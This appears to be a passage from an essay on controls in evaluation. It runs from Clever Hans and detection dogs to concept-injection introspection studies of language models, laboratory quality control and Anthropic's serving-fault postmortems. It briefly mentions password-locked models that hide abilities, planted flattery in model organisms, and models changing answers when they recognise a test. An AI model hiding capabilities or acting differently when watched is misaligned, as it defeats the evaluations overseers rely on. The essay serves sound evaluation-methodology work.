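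A third group could have worked with an experienced biologist who answered questions but didn't touch the equipment. If 30% of that group had completed the core tasks, the low and similar rates in the other two groups would be much better evidence that the language models gave little help. If only 6% had done so, the tasks would have been too hard or the trial too short for even expert advice to help visibly, and we could learn almost nothing about the usefulness of language models or the internet by comparing them.

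## Applying controls to animals and to AI self-reports

Researchers who test animals need controls too. An animal can't explain how it reached an answer, and it may pass by using a clue that nobody noticed or fail because the test doesn't suit it.

### How Clever Hans got his answers

In Berlin in 1904, the horse Clever Hans appeared to read, add and name musical notes, giving his answers by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with two kinds of trial. In one, the questioner knew the answer, and in the other, nobody present did. To test addition, for example, two people each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so neither knew the sum. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, reports these results:

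| Test | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

The trials in which the questioner knew the answer were a positive control. Pfungst alternated them with trials in which the questioner did not know it, so a tired or unwilling horse would have failed both kinds.

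He then used large blinders to find out how Hans was getting the answers. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he couldn't. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort can't explain the failures. Pfungst eventually found that questioners were unknowingly signaling to the horse. They bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, which made Hans start tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right number, which made him stop. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20.

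An earlier set of blinders had been too small. Observers were sure that Hans couldn't see the questioner in only 25 of the 108 trials with them, and he got 24% of those right. In another 39 trials they couldn't tell, and he got 72% right. Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, counted the doubtful trials as ones where the horse couldn't see. Combining the two groups gives about 53% correct, which would suggest that Hans could often answer correctly without seeing the questioner. Pfungst avoided this mistake by checking whether the blinders had worked.

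Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions he only thought, and he had also tested this himself by trying to block the sound, for instance with ear-muffs. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong with the sound supposedly blocked and all 28 right without the block, as von Osten had predicted. When Pfungst repeated the test, Hans answered correctly in some of the blocked trials too. Von Osten had probably given the horse the signals that fitted his theory. A control can therefore confirm a false theory if the person running it knows which result the theory predicts.

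Animal researchers still seldom report blinding. Burghardt and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing Observer Bias in Behavioral Studies*, surveyed papers in five leading animal-behaviour journals and found that fewer than 10% reported it. Some of the other researchers may have blinded their observers without mentioning it, but readers can't tell which.

### Handlers' beliefs and detection dogs

When a police dog searches for drugs or explosives, a handler watches it and decides when it has found something. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested whether handlers' expectations affect the result. Eighteen certified teams searched four rooms in a church, twice each. The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents and that red paper marked a scent's location in two of the rooms. There were no drugs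 or explosives in any room, so every alert was false. To attract the dogs, the researchers hid sausage and tennis balls in two rooms, one of which was also marked with paper.

Handlers reported 225 alerts in 144 searches. The average number of alerts didn't differ between the four rooms, but the locations of the alerts did. In rooms with red paper, alerts clustered at the paper, and according to UC Davis (2011), more occurred there than at the sausage and tennis balls. Searches without any alert were more common in the unmarked rooms.

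The researchers recorded the handlers' calls but did not film the dogs. Handlers may have unconsciously signalled to their dogs, as Hans's questioners did, or mistaken ordinary sniffing near the paper for an alert. The study also had no positive control. No room contained a real scent, so the results show how often these teams report drugs when there are none, but not how well they find drugs that are present.

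A later study with a null result doesn't necessarily contradict this one. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, had 59 teams search three areas, the last of them empty. They told half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and told the other half nothing. False alerts were about equally common in the two groups, but in a questionnaire afterwards the groups also reported similar expectations of finding a scent in the last area. The instructions may not have changed what handlers believed, in which case the null result doesn't show that beliefs are harmless. The questionnaire is also an imperfect manipulation check, because handlers answered it after searching the area and might have misremembered their expectations.

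A better design keeps the answer from everyone who could reveal it. In *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, neither the handler nor the operator knew which box held the target. The handler faced away while the dog searched. The operator watched by video and entered the dog's choice, and a coloured light then signalled whether the handler should reward the dog.

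### A test the species can pass

Blinding stops an animal from passing a test for the wrong reason, but the animal can still fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) placed food out of reach above elephants and offered them sticks, which chimpanzees would use to knock it down. The elephants didn't use them. An elephant has to hold a stick in its trunk, which it also uses to smell and feel for food. When the researchers provided a large plastic cube, a seven-year-old male moved it under the food and stood on it. Testing him only with sticks would have wrongly suggested that he couldn't solve the problem.

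A positive control for an animal test should be a task that requires the same senses and movements but not the ability being tested. Before testing whether an elephant will use a stick to get food that is too high to reach, researchers could check whether it will use one to pull in food it can already touch. If it won't, its failure to get the higher food is weak evidence about its problem-solving.

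*Explosive detection canines in the field* describes a similar control for detection dogs, an odour recognition test in which a target scent is easy to smell but hidden from view, in a line with distracting scents and blanks. A dog that fails this test may not know the scent at all, while one that passes and then misses explosives in a car has probably had trouble with the search.

The control also has to use the same conditions as the main test. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine dogs worked with two handlers, and three found nothing with the second one. They were more distracted with that handler and spent less time sniffing. If the control had tested the dogs' sense of smell with the first handler and the main test had used the second, researchers might have wrongly blamed the failures on the difficulty of the search.

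Negative controls can fail just as easily. The editorial *Working Dogs* recounts how researchers training dogs to detect disease in urine noticed a sudden drop in performance. They traced it to the dipsticks used for urine tests. During training, the dogs had been relying partly on whether a sample had been dipped.

### Planting a thought in a language model

A language model can describe its own states fluently, but it learned to do so from human text, so its descriptions may be unrelated to what is happening inside it. Concept injection creates an internal event that researchers know is present. They find a pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, and add it to the model's activations while it works.

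Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told models that someone might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. In sham runs, Lindsey asked the same question without injecting anything. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, summarise the results by saying that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected thoughts about 20% of the time and made almost no false reports. If there were no false reports in 100 sham runs, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of false reports is below about 3%.

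In Lindsey's main example, Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned an injected thought before it had written anything about capital letters. The order matters because a model that had already written about shouting could have inferred from its own text that something was odd. Lindsey warns that other details of the answer, such as a remark that the thought was "overly intense", may be embellishments prompted by the question.

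Sham runs can't rule out the possibility that adding a pattern to a model's activations might make it more likely to say "yes" to anything, because nothing gets added in a sham run. To check for this, researchers can inject the concept and ask an unrelated question whose answer is plainly "no". If the model starts saying "yes" to that as well, its claims to notice injections are suspect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) lists a study that found such a shift towards "yes", and another in which models couldn't reliably tell a change to their internal activity from a change to their input. Naming the concept correctly is stronger evidence than a "yes", but an injected concept can also affect the model's words directly, without the model noticing the injection.

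### Scoring yes-or-no reports

A score for these reports has to combine the hit rate, which is the share of altered runs where the model reports a change, with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sham runs where it does. Ferrara uses two such scores. The first is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1.

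The second score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting as half. For plain yes-or-no answers it simplifies to

AUROC = 0.5 + (hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

| Model's behaviour | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always says "no" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
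| Says "yes" rarely, but usually correctly | 20% | 1% | 1.48 | 0.595 |
| Says "yes" often, with some mistakes | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.80 |

A model that always says "yes" detects every alteration, but it also says "yes" when nothing was altered, so subtracting one rate from the other leaves zero. The last two rows have similar d′ values because d′ is meant to measure how well a model can tell the two cases apart, however cautious it is about saying "yes". AUROC computed on yes-or-no answers is much lower for the cautious model.

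A rate of exactly 0% or 100% would make z infinite, so researchers usually adjust it by half a trial, turning 100 out of 100 into 99.5%. With this adjustment, the highest possible d′ from 100 altered and 100 sham runs is 5.15.

### Asking eight models whether something changed

Ferrara's study, published in August 2026, includes over 78,000 measurements on eight open-weight models, the largest with about 15 billion parameters. Each trial starts with a question from an ordinary benchmark. Ferrara runs the model normally, then again while altering one part of its internal activity, for example by setting it to zero. Ferrara asks the model whether its computation changed and how confident it is, and in some experiments also where the change happened and what kind it was.

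The study has two controls besides sham runs. In one, the software adds a random pattern to the model's activity to test whether the model notices the particular alteration or just any disturbance. In the other, an unaltered copy of the model answers the same questions using only the visible text. If the copy does equally well, an outside reader could have guessed the content of the reports from that text.

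The main results come from three sets of experiments. A pair is one altered run and its matching sham run, both with readable answers.

| Experiments | Models | Pairs | d′ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alteration in the middle of each model | 8 | 508 | 0.000 (−0.041 to 0.043) |
| Alterations of several strengths | 2 | 11,216 | 0.004 (0.002 to 0.006) |
| Other components and depths | 3 | 1,113 | 0.022 (0.000 to 0.046) |

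The AUROC in the second row is 0.5007, so the models reported a change about 14 more times per 10,000 altered runs than per 10,000 sham runs. The interval excludes zero, but the difference is too small to use for monitoring a model.

Of the two models in that row, Qwen2.5-7B almost never reported a change, while Mistral-7B nearly always did. In the eight-model experiments, Mistral answered "yes" in 95% of readable altered runs and 90% of readable sham runs. Someone who looked only at the altered runs might have concluded that it was excellent at introspection.

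The headline figure of 0.5007 covers only Gemma and Phi-4, which had 88 pairs each. The evidence on the other six models is weaker. A model that noticed 20% of alterations and never raised a false alarm, like Claude in Lindsey's experiments, would produce about 18 hits in 88 pairs, which would be hard to miss. But the smallest Qwen model had only 10 usable pairs and a DeepSeek model had 12, so the same ability would have produced about two hits and could easily have gone unnoticed.

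Both models had too few pairs because most of their answers were unreadable. DeepSeek's model often used up its 512 tokens while still reasoning. A ninth model, Qwen3-14B, had only 128 tokens and gave a readable answer in 5 of 384 trials. Ferrara attributes this to how the study questioned the model and excludes it. Qwen3-14B had much the same problem as the elephant with the stick, since the test required a form of answer that didn't suit how the model works.

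Unreadable answers also affect the main estimate. They were more common in altered runs than in sham runs, and the scores above exclude them. Counting them as not reporting a change lowers d′ in the two-model experiments from 0.004 to −0.122. Ferrara uses an equivalence test to put the models' advantage below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC, but that bound covers only chance variation, and the scoring of unreadable answers changes the result by much more. Under either scoring method, the models show no useful ability to detect the alterations.

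### Two objections to the null result

To check whether the test was sensitive enough to detect introspection in any model, Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 400 altered runs and 400 sham runs, then tested it on 100 new alterations and 100 sham runs. The trained copy got all 200 right, which gives the maximum d′ of 5.15. The questions, the software that reads the answers and the scoring can therefore register a correct report when a model makes one.

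This positive control tested only one kind of alteration, replacing the activity at the first three tokens with a random pattern. Other experiments in the study set activity to zero or scaled it up or down, and the trained model's success doesn't show that it would have detected those changes.

Another objection is that the alterations may have left nothing inside the model to report. Ferrara tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. After training on 144 examples, the probe classified 46 of 48 new ones correctly for Qwen2.5-7B and 36 of 48 for Mistral. As a negative control, Ferrara retrained each probe 200 times with shuffled labels, and none of these versions matched the original. At the deeper layers tested, closer to where the model produces its answer, the original probes made no mistakes.

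So the information was there, and a probe trained on labelled examples could extract it. This doesn't show that the rest of the model could use it. The probe learns to detect exactly the trace that the researcher left, whereas an untrained model hasn't learned to connect that trace with the word "yes".

### What the trained model does and doesn't tell us

The trained model's perfect score shows that the instrument works, but it doesn't show that an untrained model could pass. As with password-locked models, the training may have taught the ability or only revealed it. Macar and colleagues think training reveals it. They cite a study in which lightly trained models detected up to 95.5% of alterations and named 71.2% of new concepts, with no false alarms, and they conclude that models already have an ability that ordinary prompting fails to bring out. Ferrara describes the same kind of success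 as building a missing path from internal state to verbal report. Both descriptions fit a model that fails before training and passes after it. Success after only a few examples would favour the view that training reveals the ability, but neither result comes from training that brief.

Ferrara's null result doesn't contradict Lindsey's positive one. Lindsey tested much larger models and injected meaningful concepts, while Ferrara mostly disrupted activity without adding a concept that a model could name.

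The results with random patterns are another reason to be cautious about the null result. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 38% of runs with a random pattern, about 7% of runs with the planned alteration and about 5% of sham runs. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B also said "yes" more often with the random pattern than with the planned alteration. Ferrara concludes that the models were reacting to disturbance in general and had no access to what specifically had been altered. That may well be right, and the random pattern may also have biased the models towards answering "yes". But a random pattern is a real change to a model's computation, so "yes" was the correct answer. The null result therefore applies only to the planned alterations, and some of these models may still be able to detect larger or different disturbances.

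Qwen2.5-7B's confidence ratings also contained some information that its answers didn't. Its answer in every readable run was that nothing had changed, but its average confidence was 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in sham runs. Using confidence to separate altered runs from sham runs gives an AUROC of 0.647. This was the best result among eight models, and Ferrara didn't correct for selecting it. The lower confidence could also be a side effect of disrupting the model rather than a sign that it detected the change.

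### Consciousness has no agreed AI test case

Ferrara knew which runs the software had altered, but nobody has comparable knowledge of which AI systems are conscious or have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. No AI system is an agreed positive case, and people dispute whether today's language models are negative cases. Without labelled cases, researchers can't measure the sensitivity or specificity of a test for AI consciousness.

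Researchers also can't create the missing cases in the usual way. They could train a model to say that it suffers, and use it to check whether an evaluation detects claims of suffering. But they wouldn't know whether the training had also created suffering, which is what a welfare test is supposed to determine. A three-line program that prints "I am in pain" is about as close as anyone can get to an agreed negative case. It's worth using, but only the crudest tests would mistake it for something that suffers.

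In *Tests for Consciousness in Humans and Beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) propose starting with cases people agree on. Researchers would first validate a test on human adults who can say whether they were conscious, then extend it cautiously to brain-injured patients, infants, other animals and perhaps AI.

Casarotto and colleagues took the first steps of this kind earlier, in *Stratification of Unresponsive Patients by an Independently Validated Index of Brain Complexity* (2016). Their test sends a magnetic pulse into the brain and measures the complexity of the electrical response. They calibrated it on 150 people who could confirm whether they had been conscious, and found a cutoff that perfectly separated the conscious and unconscious states. They chose the cutoff using those same people, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

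They then tested patients who couldn't communicate. The test indicated consciousness in 36 of 38 patients whose behaviour showed minimal signs of it, and in 9 of 43 whose behaviour showed none. Those nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the test may have been wrong about them. They had no independent way to tell which, even though these patients had human brains like those of the people used to calibrate the test.

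Applying these controls to AI is a far bigger step than applying them to animals, because a language model has no brain to send a pulse into, and a cutoff for human brain responses has no clear meaning for its activations. Researchers could turn to behaviour instead, as they do with animals. If an injured crab tends its wound and gives up a good shelter to avoid more shocks, that is some evidence that it feels pain, partly because the crab can't have learned from people how a creature in pain behaves.

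A language model trained on vast amounts of human text can reproduce the behaviour that people treat as a sign of feeling, whether or not it feels anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). Suppose that 90% of conscious people and 5% of unconscious ones show some marker. Seeing the marker in a person then multiplies the odds that they are conscious by 18. But if training on human text would make 90% of language models show the marker even without consciousness, and 90% of conscious models would show it too, then seeing it in a model would not be evidence either way. The calibration on people would still be accurate, but it would not apply to models. A model may also change its answers when it recognises a welfare test, which is another difference from the human cases.

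The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed keeping a system away from human writing about consciousness and testing whether it comes up with such ideas itself. A pass would be harder to dismiss as imitation. But people learn to talk about experience from other people, and nobody knows whether a conscious system without that help would be able to describe its experience. To interpret a failure, researchers would need a conscious being that had passed the test despite being raised without such language, and they don't have one.

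## Repeating controls after changes and diagnosing a failed one

A positive control shows only that an evaluation worked when someone ran the control. The CDC requires both controls in every run of its virus test, because a bad batch of ingredients can spoil a test that worked the day before. The parts of an AI evaluation change too, sometimes without the evaluator's knowledge.

### Why a passed control expires

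Evaluators often test models that run on a provider's servers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the same one-letter prompt every hour to 189 of these services and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. Thirty-four of them involved models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The providers they contacted didn't confirm any particular change, so some of the 37 may be false alarms.

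Evaluators also introduce changes. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that reasoning scores depend on prompt formatting, software configuration and decoding settings.

Model graders vary as well, but a different answer doesn't always mean the grader has changed. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) asked a model to rank ten candidate solutions in each of 100 requests, then sent identical requests the next day. The ranking changed in 22 cases, although the model's name and everything else the provider disclosed stayed the same. When they repeated the experiment several times a day, rankings agreed about 80% of the time, whether the runs were hours or a day apart. The grader was inconsistent even between identical requests, and waiting a day didn't measurably increase the inconsistency. Evaluators therefore need to know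 how much a control's results normally vary before they can tell whether the grader has changed.

A control can also stop being useful when the tests get harder or the models get better. Suppose two reference models score 70% and 55%, and evaluators then switch to harder questions on which they score 3% and 2%. The models still differ, but the evaluation can barely detect it. If two new models instead score 98% and 99% on the old questions, the control will still pass because the reference models still score 70% and 55%, even though the evaluation has little room left to separate the new models. Evaluators should therefore replace the reference models from time to time with ones that score close to the models under test. Running the old and new reference models together for a while keeps results comparable across the change.

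### A routine from medical laboratories

US medical laboratories must run controls at least once on each day they test patients' samples. For a test that gives a number, they need two control materials of different concentrations, according to a summary of the rules by New York's Wadsworth Center (2021). Laboratories must get acceptable control results before reporting patients' results (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). Their manuals must also include instructions for staff on what to do when a control fails (eCFR).

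To find a control's normal range, a laboratory tests it on at least 20 different days and calculates the mean and standard deviation, according to Medical Algorithms. Staff then plot each new result by date on a chart with lines marking the mean and one, two and three standard deviations on either side.

The contract evaluation could use the same routine. Its reference system is an open-weight model that the evaluators run themselves, and its degraded system is the same model with half of each contract hidden. Suppose that over 20 days the reference averages 70% and the degraded system 55%, each with an SD of 1 point. The evaluators stop and investigate if either score moves more than 3 points, or three SDs, from its average. If the two scores vary independently, the gap between them has an SD of about 1.4 points, so they also stop if the gap falls below about 11 points, which is three SDs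 below its average of 15.

Plotting both systems helps to locate a fault:

| Reference system | Degraded system | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to about 55% | Stays the same | The software now hides half of every contract |
| Stays the same | Rises to about 70% | The software no longer hides any text |
| Falls | Falls by a similar amount | A stricter grader or a broken tool |
| Rises | Rises by a similar amount | A more lenient grader or leaked answers |

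Evaluators can also save a set of answers from both systems and regrade them each time. The answers never change, so a lasting shift in their grades must come from a change in the grading.

Limits that are too narrow cause frequent false alarms. *Repeated, Repeated, Got Lucky!* (2001), by the laboratory-training company Westgard QC, reports that limits of 2 SD have a false-alarm rate of 5% with one control, 9% with two and 14% with three. An evaluator who ran two controls every week would get about five false alarms a year. Limits of 3 SD would reduce that to about one every three and a half years, but a real shift of 2 SD would trigger an alarm in only 16% of runs instead of 50%. Laboratories often combine rules, for example by also stopping when two results in a row are more than 2 SD from the mean on the same side. Westgard (2026) puts the false-alarm rate for a full set of such rules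 at 3% with two controls.

More frequent checks need wider limits. If Chauvin and colleagues had checked all 189 services every hour with a limit of 3 SD, they could have expected about six false alarms a day even with normally distributed data. They set their limit at 12 SD above the recent average and also required the change to be above a minimum size.

This kind of monitoring has also been tested with positive controls, using 58 altered versions of each of five small models. It could reliably detect the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas a monitor based on 100 algebra questions needed about one in 16 to be removed. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per service, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. A change this small may have no effect on an evaluation's scores, but an alarm is a good reason to rerun the more expensive controls. Evaluators should also rerun them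 after every change they make themselves.

An average score can stay the same while the system changes. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Accuracy also stays the same if an update loses 20 correct answers and gains 20 others, but comparing results question by question reveals the swap. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, found that this comparison could detect a 0.3% fall in accuracy across several benchmarks without flagging changes that should be harmless in theory. To save money, they recommend dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change, which cut one benchmark by almost half. It would still be wise to run the full set occasionally, because a new kind of fault might affect the dropped questions.

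### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the software that serves Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31.
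- A faulty setting introduced on August 25 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. Its behaviour changed with unrelated factors, such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on small groups of servers first, but its evaluations didn't detect the degradation that users reported. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

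The routing fault would have been hard to see in an average score. Suppose a misrouted request was 20 points less likely to get a correct answer. Average accuracy would fall by 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests misrouted, and by 3.2 points with 16% misrouted. The 870-question comparison of contract answers, which has an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point fall, would almost certainly have missed the fault for most of August. Some users had a much worse experience than average, because once a request reached the wrong server, the user's follow-up questions were likely to go there too.

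Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, and it added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment. The account doesn't include detection rates for the new evaluations.

A fault like this makes a good positive control once it has been fixed. Engineers can keep a copy of the broken version, run it alongside the repaired one, and require the evaluation to tell them apart. The fault is realistic because it actually happened, and engineers can vary its strength by sending 1%, 5% or 16% of test requests to misconfigured servers. However, an evaluation adjusted until it catches one known fault may miss others. A test for stray Thai characters, for example, wouldn't detect misrouted requests. If several past faults are available,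 engineers can use some to improve the evaluation and keep the rest to check it.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces another series of complaints to three changes in its coding tool and related products.

| Change | Active in 2026 | Results of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower performance, which Anthropic accepted in return for faster answers |
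| Removing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use |
| Word limits on the model's messages | April 16 to April 20 | No fall in weeks of testing, then a 3% fall on one evaluation in a broader set |

Anthropic says that neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product initially reproduced the problems, but it doesn't name the evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that internal evaluations caught none of the three. This isn't quite right for the change in default reasoning, since Anthropic had measured a slight loss before making it but misjudged how much the loss would matter to users.

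The word limits were 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in the final answer. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% fall for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't give the margin of error or the number of evaluations it ran, and one bad result among many could be chance. Similar falls in two models make that less likely, and removing two sentences from a prompt does little harm if the result is a false alarm.

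The idle-session bug was harder to find. If a user left a session for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, it deleted older reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. A test that starts a new session and finishes within an hour can't trigger this bug, however many times someone runs it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One was running only inside Anthropic. The other, a change to how the tool displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even testing the public version didn't reveal it. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

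A suitable test would advance the software's clock by more than an hour, resume the session, continue for several turns, and check that the model's recent reasoning was still there. The test must fail on the version with the bug and pass on the repaired one.

Anthropic used the bug as a positive control for its automated code reviewer. Given the faulty code and the other code needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. One success is weak evidence of how often the reviewer would find other bugs, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it raises false alarms.

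### Diagnosing a failed positive control

If the contract evaluation's reference and degraded systems suddenly get similar scores, the evaluators should first check, without using the evaluation, that the two systems still differ. Here they can inspect the text each system received. If the degraded system is now getting whole contracts, there is no difference to find, as in Bloom's self-promotion test. The evaluators need to repair the control before they can learn anything about the evaluation.

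If the difference is real, the next step is to read transcripts from both systems on the same questions, alongside transcripts from the last run that passed. Refusals, tool errors and unfinished answers suggest an elicitation problem, while good answers with low scores suggest a grader problem.

To check whether elicitation caused the failure, evaluators can restore the previous prompt, scaffold and token limit one at a time and see whether the reference system's performance recovers. Restoring them all at once might fix the problem without showing which change caused it.

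Next, the evaluators can check the grader by regrading saved answers, submitting some that are plainly right and plainly wrong, and reading the exact text the grader receives. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an evaluation that sent graders only the beginning and end of long answers to save money. An audit found that the graders were receiving only about 6% of the text of one long type of report. The researchers also withdrew their conclusion that these reports were the worst type of answer, because it varied with the grading method or model. Lenient graders can also hide differences, since two models' code may pass the same tests even when one model's code is much closer to usable. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that 38% of one model's attempts at coding tasks passed automated tests, but concluded that such scoring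 overestimates what models can do.

Increasing the sample size should come last, because adding questions is expensive and doesn't help if something else has removed the difference. Zhu and Zhang simulated a version of one failed experiment with about 748,000 requests, and none of 500 attempts met their standard. In about a third of their groups of solutions, at least two solutions had exactly tied scores, and more repetition could not rank those reliably. If the earlier checks find nothing wrong and the reference system is still slightly ahead, a larger sample may be enough.

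### Why a repaired evaluation needs a fresh control

The title *Repeated, Repeated, Got Lucky!* comes from a note in a laboratory's records. Someone had rerun a failed control until it passed. In another article, Westgard QC cites a 1994 survey in which most laboratories dealt with failed controls by rerunning them.

Changing an evaluation's setup until the control passes can have the same effect. An evaluation with 30% sensitivity has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts, even if none of the changes improves it. The changes may also improve detection of only that one control. Someone trying to detect planted flattery might add scenarios that bring out that kind of flattery and still miss every other kind.

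After a repair, the evaluators should stop changing the setup and test it on a control they haven't used before, such as a model organism built in a different way. They should also rerun the negative control, because a change that makes an evaluation more sensitive can also cause false alarms. Any null results since the last successful control are in doubt until the evaluators know when the fault began.

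Repeating a control is reasonable if the rule for repeats was set in advance, such as always averaging three runs. Westgard QC's *Re-emerging Issues in QC Today* accepts that such a strict rule can improve error detection, but warns that staff who are allowed to repeat controls may learn to distrust alarms. Zhu and Zhang's rules allow planned repeats but forbid repeating a request until the answers agree. When their own software failed, they disclosed the aborted run and started again under a new fixed plan.

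### Reporting the controls behind a null result

Existing guidelines cover parts of what readers need to know. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) asks for confidence intervals and effect sizes, and *LLJ Cards* (2026) asks people who use model graders to explain how they validated the results and what the limitations are. For a null result, the report should also describe the controls. Suppose the contract evaluators want to report that an update did not noticeably lower a model's accuracy:

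| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Known difference and how they confirmed it | Half of each contract hidden, confirmed by inspecting the model's input |
| Result of the positive control | 70% with whole contracts, 55% with half |
| Result of the negative control | A difference reported in 5 of 100 comparisons with nothing planted |
| Smallest detectable difference | 3 points, with 80% probability |
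| Result for the update | A fall of 0.2 points, with its confidence interval and the equivalence bound set in advance |
| Dates and versions | When they ran the controls, the versions of the model, prompt, scaffold, grader and serving software, and any changes since |
| Blinding | Graders didn't know which version wrote each answer |
| Failures and repairs | One failed control, traced to cut-off answers, and a pass on a fresh control after the repair |
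| Cases not covered | Contracts in other languages, and sessions resumed after a break |

Zhu and Zhang recommend writing "unmeasured" for any item an evaluator can't fill in. For example, if the contract evaluators had never planted a small difference, readers would know from that entry that the evaluation might miss a fall much larger than 3 points.
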